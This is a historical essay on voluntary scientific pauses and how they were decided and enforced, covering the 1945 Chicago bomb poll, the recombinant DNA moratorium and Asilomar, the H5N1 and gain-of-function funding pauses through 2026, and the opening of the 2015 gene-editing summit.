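Ptak says Daniels polled about 250 people, which makes the turnout 60%. Daniels put the turnout at about two-thirds of the academic staff, excluding two groups he did not poll, which implies that he polled about 225 people. By either count, the 70 people who signed Szilard's petition equaled roughly 30% of the number polled. The comparison is inexact because the petition was also open to people outside the polled group, including at least one from the Argonne Laboratory, which Daniels left out.

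No option won a majority, but anyone could create one by adding options together:

| Options combined | Votes | Share | A possible headline |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1 and 2 | 92 | 61% | Most scientists favour military use |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 131 | 87% | Most scientists would accept full use eventually |
| 2 and 3 | 108 | 72% | Most scientists want a demonstration and a new chance to surrender |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 124 | 83% | Most scientists want a demonstration |
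| 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 127 | 85% | Most scientists oppose immediate full use |

People have cited several of these totals. Gest quotes Nichols's later claim that 61% favoured using the bomb "in a military setting", and notes that *U.S. News & World Report* used the 72% in 1960. Gizmodo's *Take the same ethics poll* quotes Ptak's figure of 87% for some sort of military use. Mitchell (2025), in *On July 4, 1945*, mistakenly reads the poll as showing that more than 80% wanted only a demonstration. Options 2 and 3 allowed full use if Japan still refused to surrender, and only the 11% who chose option 4 wanted just a demonstration.

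Every majority in the table includes option 2, so the meaning of those majorities depends on what its 69 supporters thought a "military demonstration" was. It could have meant exploding a bomb over an empty part of Japan, or attacking a naval base with few civilians nearby. Kirstein notes that officials often used the phrase as a euphemism for bombing a full range of targets, including cities. Compton, who sat on the panel that had endorsed direct military use, told Nichols that option 2 matched his own preference. But the option included a chance to surrender before "full use", which suggests that the first explosion would be something less.

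Some of the 69 may have meant an attack and the rest a display that would kill nobody. A majority of the 150 voters were willing to begin with an attack if at least 53 of the 69 meant one, and a majority opposed doing so if at least 18 meant a harmless display. Daniels's results can't show how many meant each.

The question also steered the answers. According to Foreign Policy in Focus' *If They'd Listened to the Scientists*, the question was how new weapons "should be used in the Japanese war", which presumed that the United States would use them. No option matched Szilard's petition, so a scientist who wanted the government to publish its terms and give Japan a chance to surrender, without any demonstration, had to choose something else.

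The results would have been much clearer if Daniels had asked two separate questions: whether the first bomb should be dropped on people, and whether the United States should use the weapon without restriction if Japan still refused to surrender.

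## Recombinant DNA: from a conference vote to the Asilomar statement

In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. The pause lasted seven months, and no one is known to have broken it. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) identifies the physicists' silence of 1940 as the closest precedent. The physicists, however, had continued their research and withheld only the results.

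### What biologists could do and what they feared

A restriction enzyme is a protein that cuts DNA at a particular sequence. In 1972, biologists in California found that one of these enzymes, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends that attach to any DNA cut with it. A researcher could use it to join a frog gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry, and put the plasmid into the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which would copy the frog gene as it multiplied. Stanley Cohen of Stanford University and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, published the basic method with two colleagues in November 1973, as Cohen (2013) recalls in *DNA cloning*.

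Biologists hoped to use the technique to study single genes and to make drugs such as insulin in bacteria. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) reports that they were also terrified of accidentally creating new diseases. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so a strain with a new gene for a toxin or for antibiotic resistance might spread from a laboratory worker to other people. Most laboratories used a strain called K-12, which biologists generally believed could not survive outside the laboratory. Some still worried that it might pass its new genes to hardier bacteria before it died.

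Many of the researchers had little training in handling germs. They handled viruses on open benches and sucked up cultures by mouth through a glass tube, with only a cotton plug to protect them, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Donald Fredrickson, who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975 to 1981.

The first halt was the decision of one man, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. In 1971 he was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned him to object, and later compared the situation to the time before Hiroshima. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment that autumn. But he had authority only over his own laboratory, and the restriction enzyme EcoRI soon made this kind of experiment much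 easier.

### A vote on the last morning, June 1973

In June 1973, about 130 scientists attended the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a private research meeting in New Hampshire. On Thursday, Boyer described what EcoRI could do, and someone remarked that scientists could now combine any DNA they liked. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss the dangers. Singer and Söll set aside half an hour on Friday, the last morning, when many participants had left.

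Those still at the conference decided by majority vote. A large majority wanted to ask the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine to set up a committee on the hazards. They split almost evenly on whether to publish the request, with the count usually given as 48 to 42 in favour. The 48 were 53% of those voting but only 37% of the 130 people who had attended.

The organisers' letter does not confirm these figures. In what seems to be an early draft, Singer and Soll (1973) report only that a "majority of those attending the Conference" had recognised the possible hazard and voted to write. Peterson also calls the majority for publication slim but gives no numbers.

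Singer and Söll then sent a draft to everyone who had taken part in the conference. Participants could suggest changes, add their names, or object to sending or publishing the letter. They strongly supported sending it and again narrowly favoured publication. This second round is better evidence of what the conference wanted because it included those who had left early.

It also let the chairs correct the tone. The draft called some hybrid molecules "potentially hazardous", and one biologist who read it objected that nobody knew whether they were. According to Fredrickson's summary, the version published in *Science* in September said only that the hybrids "might" prove hazardous.

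Publishing the letter brought at least one member into the group that proposed the pause. Richard Roblin, a Harvard microbiologist, remembered the letter while preparing a lecture on bioethics and wrote to the academy to ask what had happened. The academy referred him to Berg, whom it had asked to lead the response. Berg invited him to join the group.

### The Berg letter, July 1974

Berg and six colleagues met for a day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on April 17, 1974. They planned an international conference for the following February, but realised that other biologists might do some of the worrying experiments, such as joining DNA from a herpes virus to a plasmid, before then. According to Fredrickson, Berg later recalled that Norton Zinder, one of the six, said that if they "had any guts at all" they would ask their colleagues to hold off.

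The group worked by consensus. Some members thought that even suggesting a moratorium infringed on scientists' freedom to choose their own research, but they all agreed that colleagues should defer two types of experiment:

- making plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to produce toxins, that those bacteria did not already have;
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

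The scientists disagreed about joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids, which covered many more experiments with very different levels of risk. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, they asked only that such work "not be undertaken lightly". Because they needed to agree, they had limited the pause to experiments that worried all of them.

*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) set no end date for the pause. It asked biologists to wait until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. In practice, everyone could expect a decision at the February conference. The pause also applied to the signers, who asked others to join them in waiting.

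None of the original seven signers was an expert on plasmids. When Cohen learned this, he feared that they would restrict his field and spare their own, and he threatened to write a rival letter. Berg invited him to sign, along with Boyer and two Stanford colleagues, Ronald Davis and David Hogness, which brought the number of signers to eleven.

Berg had therefore won over several of the people most able to do the deferred experiments, whereas Szilard had failed to win over Joliot in 1939. It probably helped that Boyer, Davis and Hogness could continue some of their own research. Their work joining fruit-fly DNA to plasmids fell into the category that required only careful thought. The original seven had disagreed about that category before the others joined, so its milder wording was not simply a favour to the new signers.

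Philip Handler, the academy's president, did not want the request to look like a private letter between scientists. The academy made Berg's group an official committee and endorsed its recommendations. Reviewers also shifted the emphasis from the signers' own sacrifice to a call for all scientists to join them. The academy's support gave the request more prestige, but the academy had no authority to order anyone to stop.

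### Why the pause held

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". That is probably true, or nearly true, but nobody inspected laboratories to confirm it.

Few laboratories could yet do the experiments, and many of the people running them knew one another. Some heard about the request from a colleague before it appeared in print. Daniel Nathans, a member of Berg's group, outlined it at a workshop in Belgium in May 1974, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports that the audience generally agreed with him. David Baltimore, another member, described it at Cold Spring Harbor soon afterwards.

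The pause was voluntary in name, but some biologists who ignored it risked their colleagues' disapproval and also trouble with their funders. Britain's Medical Research Council effectively banned the listed experiments, and the French government's research funding agency imposed a similar moratorium when it reviewed grants that summer. One company that sold restriction enzymes enclosed a notice that customers must not use them for the deferred experiments.

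Waiting was also easy for most scientists, because they could do other recombinant DNA experiments in the meantime. They could tell whether an experiment was on the list, whereas AI developers could not easily tell whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4", the threshold in the 2023 request to stop training. A few scientists did make sacrifices. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, stopped plasmid experiments he had already begun and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions.

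An academic biologist had very little to gain from secretly breaking the pause. Scientists get credit for a discovery by publishing it, and a paper describing a deferred experiment would have exposed its author. This incentive did not apply to secret government research. The Soviet Union was expanding a hidden biological weapons programme in the 1970s, and Western biologists could not tell whether its scientists were observing the pause.

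Biologists had not always kept an earlier safety agreement. In the early 1970s Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, had made hybrids of SV40 and a virus that causes respiratory infections. He would share them only with researchers who acknowledged the danger and promised to take precautions. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, told Lewis he had ways to force him to hand over samples. The NIH later backed Lewis's terms and had recipients sign a memorandum, but Fredrickson reports that several broke it.

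Lewis's rules governed everyday laboratory habits that outsiders could not see, and they applied for as long as someone kept the virus. Following them was harder than refraining from a few unusual experiments for seven months.

### Asilomar, February 1975

The international conference took place at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, from February 24 to 27, 1975. Peterson counts 133 molecular biologists, 50 of them from outside the United States, as well as 16 journalists and four lawyers. Berg took advice on whom to invite but made the final list himself. The journalists could attend if they published nothing until the conference ended.

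Baltimore told the participants at the start that if they could not reach a consensus, they had nobody else to turn to. The lawyers later pointed out that this was not quite true, but his warning put pressure on everyone to agree.

On the second day, a working group on plasmids proposed six classes of experiment, from those with insignificant risks to those too dangerous for anyone to do. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist at Stanford, worried about the group's recommendations "crystallizing into legislation". Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, called for ending the moratorium without such restrictions. Singer immediately asked him what had changed in six months.

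Two ideas made agreement easier. One was to match the strictness of the precautions to the risk of each experiment, so participants no longer had to choose between allowing everything and banning everything. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, championed the other idea, biological containment. Researchers would use bacteria and viruses designed to die outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do less harm.

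Lewis argued most persistently for caution. The other members of the working group on animal viruses thought that most experiments could restart under existing rules for tumour viruses, but he wrote a minority report asking colleagues to wait until safer carriers for the DNA were available. A day later, the group unanimously endorsed biological as well as physical containment for experiments that put viral or animal DNA into bacteria. Lewis got part of what he wanted because the group sought consensus; a majority vote would only have recorded his dissent.

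On Wednesday evening, the lawyers discussed the negligence claims that might follow if someone fell ill, and suggested that the US secretary of labor might have the final say over laboratory rules. In Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. Berg and the other organisers spent the night writing a provisional statement.

#### How the statement passed

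Every participant had a copy of the draft statement on Thursday morning, and the meeting had to finish by noon. When someone asked whether they would vote on each paragraph, Berg said he preferred a less formal way of reaching consensus. Brenner then proposed testing support for one sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Participants raised their hands, and Berg recorded overwhelming agreement.

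The participants argued about the details for the rest of the morning and held further votes by show of hands. As the lunch bell rang, Berg asked who supported the whole text as a provisional statement. Cohen protested that he could not support it without seeing the wording, which had changed during the debate. Berg then asked who opposed it, and observers counted four or five hands.

Fredrickson's sources together name five dissenters: Lederberg, Watson, Cohen, Waclaw Szybalski of the University of Wisconsin and Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute in Paris. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) mentions only Lederberg and Watson, who warned that regulating risks that nobody could measure might bring police into the laboratory. Fredrickson's list is more reliable because he consulted recordings of the conference and interviewed participants.

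Nobody counted the votes in favour, but five opponents would have been less than 4% of the biologists attending. Some supporters were unenthusiastic. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, thought too few participants had ever handled dangerous germs, and later called the group "a bunch of innocents abroad". He told Fredrickson he had voted yes because he had not had time to consider all the issues.

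Serious objections remained when Berg called the vote. Although people usually describe the result as a consensus, it was closer to a very lopsided majority vote after an attempt at consensus. The difference matters most for Cohen, whose objection was about procedure. An extra hour to read out the final wording might have resolved his objection, but it would not have eased Lederberg's fear of legislation.

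The organisers revised the text over the next two months, and the academy reviewed it before *Science* published it in June as *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975). Under the statement, most experiments could restart with precautions that depended on their risk, but biologists were still expected to defer the riskiest ones, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous germs.

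### The NIH guidelines

The day after the conference, a new NIH advisory committee met for the first time and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The invited biologists had approved the statement by a show of hands, and complying with it was now a condition of their grants.

The advisory committee drafted the full guidelines, but this time an official made the decision. Fredrickson, the director of the NIH, issued the guidelines on June 23, 1976, after a public hearing. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory with careful practices, to P4, a sealed facility like those used for the deadliest viruses. They also set three levels of biological containment and prohibited several kinds of experiment. Universities had to set up committees to oversee the work, and a laboratory that broke the rules could lose its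 NIH funding.

The sanction affected only people who wanted that money. Private companies could ignore the guidelines, although many said they would follow them. In a letter from this period, Singer argued that the rules should cover all recombinant DNA work in the country, whoever paid for it, and that this would require a federal law. Congress considered several bills over the next two years but passed none.

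Even a funded laboratory could break the rules. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified while racing to put the rat insulin gene into bacteria. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved plasmid, but the public did not learn of the breach until September. By 1977, a successful experiment could bring commercial rewards as well as scientific credit, so researchers had more reason to break the rules than in 1974.

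The Asilomar statement ended the pause in one morning, but the precautions that replaced it took years to dismantle. The NIH did not substantially relax the restrictions until the end of 1978, when further research had made the feared accidents look much less likely. It published revised guidelines in January 1979. Singer told Yanow in *Interview with Dr. Maxine F. Singer* (1979) that these included procedures for continual changes.

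### Cambridge decides for itself, 1976

Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory in an existing biology building in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its scientists objected, including the Nobel laureate George Wald, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, took up their cause. The city council held a public hearing on the day the NIH issued its guidelines. Two weeks later it called a three-month moratorium on experiments at the P3 and P4 levels, and later extended it into early 1977.

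The city also appointed a citizens' panel, the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. Its members included a nurse, a structural engineer, a nun who worked in hospital administration and the owner of a heating-oil business. None of them did recombinant DNA research. They spent months questioning scientists on both sides.

In January 1977 the panel unanimously recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with some additional safeguards. The members argued that the value of knowledge did not justify exposing the public to a risk unless informed citizens were willing to accept it. In February the council passed an ordinance that required safer bacterial strains for P3 experiments, prohibited P4 experiments and set up a local committee to oversee the work. The ordinance applied to companies as well as universities, which closed the gap that worried Singer, but only within the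 city.

The Cambridge panel, made up of residents who would live near the laboratory, reached a conclusion broadly similar to that of the Asilomar scientists, who had decided when to restart their own experiments. This is evidence against the fear that a lay panel would ban what it did not understand. But the panel had an easier task than the scientists had in February 1975, because it could draw on detailed NIH rules and eighteen more months of debate. The Cambridge moratorium was also local, so biologists in other cities could continue the same experiments.

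### The dispute over Asilomar as a model

On the third day of the Asilomar conference, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists. The signers, who worked at Harvard, MIT and Boston University, did not believe molecular biologists were "capable of wisely regulating this development alone". They wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a part in the decision. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

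The organisers had invited one of the signers, Jonathan Beckwith of Harvard, who could not come. He suggested a younger member of the group in his place, but the organisers declined because they wanted senior scientists, not representatives of organisations. That rule favoured people with successful careers in the field, who had the most to gain from restarting the work.

The agenda was narrow too. Participants discussed how to do the experiments safely, but not whether society wanted genetic engineering at all or how to prevent its use in weapons. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes that they did not include Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons and could have explained that threat. They also gave little attention to commercial interests, although Stanford had applied for a patent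 on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause.

The historian Sheldon Krimsky, who had served on the Cambridge panel, listed in detail the conference's weaknesses as a way to make policy. According to Fredrickson, he criticised the choice of participants, the unclear decision-making, the limits on discussion, the handling of dissent and the lack of public involvement. He suggested the organisers could have asked health organisations for nominations, invited anyone to submit papers, and included groups concerned with workers' safety. Krimsky admitted that a more open meeting might have lost control of the issues.

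Later scholars have criticized Asilomar more broadly. Botelho notes that researchers who study science and society have long regarded it as insular self-regulation. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that its main legacy is the idea that scientists should keep the public's trust by governing themselves, rather than any particular rule.

Asilomar's defenders reply that the scientists voluntarily drew attention to a danger in their own work before anyone had been hurt. They invited journalists and listened to lawyers who told them that the public would insist on a say. They also had only three and a half days to agree on which experiments could restart, a question that required technical knowledge few outsiders had. Fredrickson adds that it would be unfair to judge the conference by what biologists learned later, whether that the feared epidemics never came or that the technique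 had enormous benefits.

The defenders have a good case for the pause and the first set of safety rules. A full public debate would have taken much longer, and some biologists might have lost patience and resumed the experiments. But the critics are right that agreement among specialists on laboratory precautions did not settle whether the public accepted the risk. The arguments in Cambridge and other cities showed that many people thought the matter was still open. Krimsky's simpler suggestions, such as inviting specialists in infectious disease and workplace safety, would have been easy for the organisers to adopt and would also have met Anderson's objection.

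Organisers of later meetings at Asilomar changed the voting rule and the guest list. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI there and adopted only principles that at least 90% of participants supported. In February 2025 the organisers of a fiftieth-anniversary meeting there invited ethicists, lawyers and social scientists as well as biologists, and made the use of AI in biotechnology a main theme.

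## Bird flu research: a 60-day pause that lasted a year

On January 20, 2012, 39 influenza researchers from around the world announced that they would stop certain bird flu experiments for 60 days, partly following the example of the recombinant DNA moratorium. The pause lasted just over a year, and the researchers themselves declared it over. In 2014 the US government stopped similar work by withholding funding, and that pause lasted more than three years.

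### The ferret experiments

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Health officials feared it might evolve to do so. The NIH funded two groups to study the possibility, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. By 2011 each group had made a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study how flu might spread in humans.

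The results were a useful warning that H5N1 could adapt to mammals. But one of the modified viruses might escape from a laboratory, or someone might use the published details to make another. Pausing experiments could reduce the risk of an escape, but not the risk from papers the groups had already written.

Officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, to review the two papers before *Science* and *Nature* printed them. On November 21, 2011, the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes the vote as unanimous. The board had no power over the journals, but the government endorsed its advice in December.

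### From a deadline to a condition

The 39 signers agreed to stop any research that would make H5N1 viruses "more transmissible in mammals", and not to experiment with live viruses already shown to spread between ferrets. CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) pointed out that they did not offer to delay the two papers.

The signers wanted time to explain the benefits and the safety measures, and to let governments and other organisations work out their policies. They did not concede that the experiments had been too dangerous. Fouchier said "It's a pity that it has come to this," and acknowledged that the organisers were also worried the government might stop the research.

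Anthony Fauci, whose institute at the NIH had sponsored both studies, said researchers were concerned about an open-ended moratorium. Michael Osterholm, a member of the NSABB, thought 60 days was too short to agree on an international plan. The NIH and other US agencies also promised to observe the pause. This made it harder for either research group to break it, since both depended partly on NIH money.

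The World Health Organization (WHO) convened 22 experts, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, on February 16 and 17. They recommended continuing the pause until the relevant authorities had fully clarified the safety and security conditions for the work, and the researchers agreed. The experts set no end date, though a WHO official hoped this clarification would take only months, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012).

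The original term would have ended on a fixed date, March 20. Under the new condition, someone had to decide whether the rules were "fully clarified", which could mean that one country had written its rules or that all of them had. The experts did not appoint anyone to decide this. At the time, Seton Hall University's *The WHO Meeting on Controversial H5N1 Research* raised the related problem that nobody had defined how the wider discussions would reach a decision.

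### Who could end the pause

In October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that some countries had met the conditions and others were close. Dutch advisers had confirmed that the precautions at Fouchier's laboratory were adequate, while Canada had decided to require its highest level of containment. The three thought it unreasonable to wait for every country to make a final decision.

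Forty researchers declared the pause over on January 23, 2013, in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013). Thirty-nine of them had signed the original pause statement and one was new, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025). Some news reports wrongly said that all 40 had announced the original pause.

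The signers said scientists should not restart the research in countries that had not yet decided on the conditions for it, including the United States, or restart US-funded research abroad. Japan was also still reviewing its policies. Fouchier planned to resume within weeks the part of his work that the NIH did not fund, while Kawaoka had to wait, according to CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013).

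The signers had the authority to end their own pause. The WHO's experts had recommended extending it, but no law required the researchers to do so. Governments and funders could still block the work, and the US government did. But the signers also decided whether the condition they had accepted in February 2012 had been met. They ended the pause when they considered it "met in some countries and close to being met in others", which is a weaker test than the one the WHO meeting had recommended.

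Fouchier said the signers did not wait for the American rules because nobody knew how long they would take. Fauci expected them within weeks, and the government issued them on February 21. Waiting would have extended the pause by only 29 days, although the signers could not be sure of that in January.

The researchers had a good reason not to wait for every country, since the slowest one could then have blocked the research indefinitely. But restarting country by country lets the most permissive government decide when the work begins again. People elsewhere share the risk, because an escaped virus would not stay within that country's borders.

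Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the restart "premature and irresponsible" because no independent body had weighed the risks against the benefits. An editorial in *Nature* also regretted the lack of such an analysis, but credited the pause with bringing more scrutiny to the claimed benefits and better explanations of safety.

The signers had never promised an independent assessment. Two of the three aims they listed when they ended the pause were to explain the work's benefits and describe its safety measures, which they could do themselves. Ebright's complaint is therefore a stronger objection to the terms of the pause than to its ending. The signers could have addressed it at the start by asking a panel without flu researchers to decide when work should resume.

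### The advisory board reverses itself

While the experiments were on hold, the NSABB met again on March 29 and 30, 2012, to consider revised versions of both papers. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012).

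The majority did not think the revised papers would help anyone misuse the research soon. They believed the mutations did not make the virus both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought the findings could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding the findings might damage international cooperation on flu.

The minority disagreed about the virus, arguing that Fouchier's modified strains spread through the air and appeared to be as harmful as the original H5N1, so his paper could quickly help someone do harm. They also doubted the benefits, because wild viruses might evolve differently from those in the laboratory and existing monitoring was too weak to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

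Board members had fewer options than in November. Francis Collins, the NIH's director, told them that export rules and freedom-of-information laws would make it impossible to quickly set up a system for sharing the details only with approved people. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that this effectively left them to choose between full publication and none. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, and several other members said they would still have preferred controlled access. The 12 votes therefore don't show that 12 members thought full publication was best, and the Chicago poll of 1945 had a similar flaw.

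Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained in a leaked letter that the NIH had designed the meeting to produce a reversal. Some of the experts who spoke did the same kind of research and would be affected by the decision, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). Osterholm directs the centre that publishes CIDRAP News, but the outlet disclosed this, and the letter had already appeared elsewhere. CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* reports that an NIH official denied the agenda favoured any outcome.

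If Osterholm was right, the size of the majority means less than it seems to, because one-sided presentations would have made members more likely to make the same mistakes. The board's independence was also questionable, because the NIH managed it, had funded both studies and funded some of its members. One member, Michael Imperiale, admitted that the thought of upsetting the NIH had crossed his mind, but said he voted according to his conscience.

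Collins and the US health secretary accepted the board's advice in April, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, seven months before the pause on experiments ended.

### The US funding pause, 2014 to 2017

In 2014, US government laboratories had several serious accidents. Staff shipped live anthrax they believed was inactivated, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these accidents involved work to make a virus more dangerous, but they made it harder to trust safety assurances.

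Scientists in the Cambridge Working Group wanted researchers to cut back on creating potential pandemic viruses until someone had made a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks and benefits and compared safer methods. Scientists for Science, a group that included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such research was essential and could be done safely. It added that the risks and benefits were hard to assess accurately because the results were often unexpected.

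That last point is true of much basic research, but it also weakens the case for going ahead. Fouchier and Kawaoka had written in January 2013 that the benefits of their work outweighed the risks. If nobody could assess either accurately, they had little basis for that conclusion.

On October 17, 2014, the White House paused new federal funding for some gain-of-function research, a broad term for experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties. The pause covered projects reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. Funding would resume when the government adopted a new policy after a "robust and broad deliberative process".

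#### How the government enforced it

Unlike the 39 flu researchers, the government could refuse to pay for an experiment. Officials initially identified 18 affected projects, according to HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014). CRS, the US Congress's research service, reported that letters went to at least 14 institutions.

The White House asked groups that already had their money to stop voluntarily, which left many unsure what to do, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. They still had a strong reason to comply, because the NIH could also withhold continuation funding, the later instalments of an existing grant.

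Enforcement depended partly on what researchers reported. In May 2016, 19 months into the pause, NIAID (2016), Fauci's institute, told EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation in New York, that its coronavirus project might include work covered by the pause. The institute based this on the group's latest progress report. A funder that relies on such reports can easily miss work that a researcher leaves out or describes vaguely.

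The head of a funding agency could exempt research that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". In December 2014 the NIH let some flu and MERS studies resume, according to Clinical Leader (2014). Some MERS researchers wanted to make mice sick so they could test drugs and vaccines. Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert who had criticised other virus experiments, agreed that this work should continue because the researchers were not trying to make the virus more contagious to people.

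Collins later said that the pause had affected 21 projects and that 10 of them had received exceptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. So many exceptions suggest that the original definition was too broad, though officials may also have found it hard to refuse researchers who asked.

#### How funding restarted

For the review, the National Academies held two public symposia, and a private contractor, Gryphon Scientific, delivered a risk-benefit analysis in April 2016. The NSABB made its recommendations the following month, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017. That December, the Department of Health and Human Services, the NIH's parent department, adopted a framework for reviewing individual proposals. The NIH lifted the pause on December 19 with its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research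 Projects* (2017).

A proposal that fell under the framework needed a review above the agency that would fund it. The NIH could fund it only if the department approved it, and could still refuse. Paused work did not restart automatically. Collins thought the 11 projects without exceptions were probably obsolete, and expected any researchers who still wanted to do them to apply again.

This restart condition was much easier to check than the one in 2012, because everyone could see whether the government had published a policy. The condition did not guarantee a good policy. The government wrote the policy, decided when it was finished and also funded the research.

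### A funding ban in 2026

The government adopted a broader policy in 2024. In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to suspend or review research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" and calling for stricter rules. The agencies suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

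The new policy, dated July 20, 2026, prohibits federal funding for seven kinds of dangerous gain-of-function research on any biological agent, not just a list of viruses. Projects that might fall under the ban need review by a body independent of the funding agencies, and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). Unlike the 2014 pause, the policy sets no condition for restarting funding, so it is a ban.

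In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes the policy and reads it as banning experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight and praised the 2014 pause, thinks the policy's vague wording could make it too strict or too lenient. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, fears it will discourage all kinds of infectious-disease research.

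The 40 suspended projects partly support these worries. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is a less obvious pandemic threat than a new flu strain. Agencies had 120 days to explain how they would apply the policy, but the projects were still suspended in September.

### What the two pauses achieved

The voluntary pause took effect immediately and across national borders, which no single government could have arranged so quickly. It gave the WHO time to publish laboratory safety guidance in July 2012 and the NIH time to consult flu researchers on the first US rules written for these experiments. Those rules required reviewers to ask whether the virus could arise naturally and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. The public controversy might have led to the rules even without a pause, since the government also issued a wider policy on dangerous biological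 research in March 2012, reviving advice the NSABB had given five years earlier.

The funding pause produced the formal risk-benefit analysis that critics had found lacking in 2013, and it lasted until the government had a procedure for judging new proposals. But it disrupted more research than the earlier pause, including some work that even critics considered reasonable. It applied only to US government money, so a privately funded laboratory could have continued throughout. In 2026 the Trump administration still needed Congress to pass a law before it could control privately funded work.

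## Gene-edited babies and mirror bacteria: agreement without enforcement

The flu researchers paused work they were already doing. Biologists have also tried to agree on limits before anyone did the work, in 2015 on editing the genes of future children and in 2024 on building bacteria from mirror-image molecules, which nobody yet knows how to do. He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, produced gene-edited babies within three years of the 2015 effort.

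### The 2015 summit and its two conditions

CRISPR is a gene-editing tool that biologists adapted from the immune system of bacteria. Using it on an embryo, egg or sperm is called germline editing. The resulting child can pass the changes on to their own children, whereas a patient whose blood cells are edited cannot.

In December 2015, American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit on gene editing in Washington. The 12 members of its organising committee agreed on a closing statement, which appears in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015). They wrote that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with germline editing in patients until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". Laboratory research on embryos could continue as long as nobody used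 an edited embryo to start a pregnancy.

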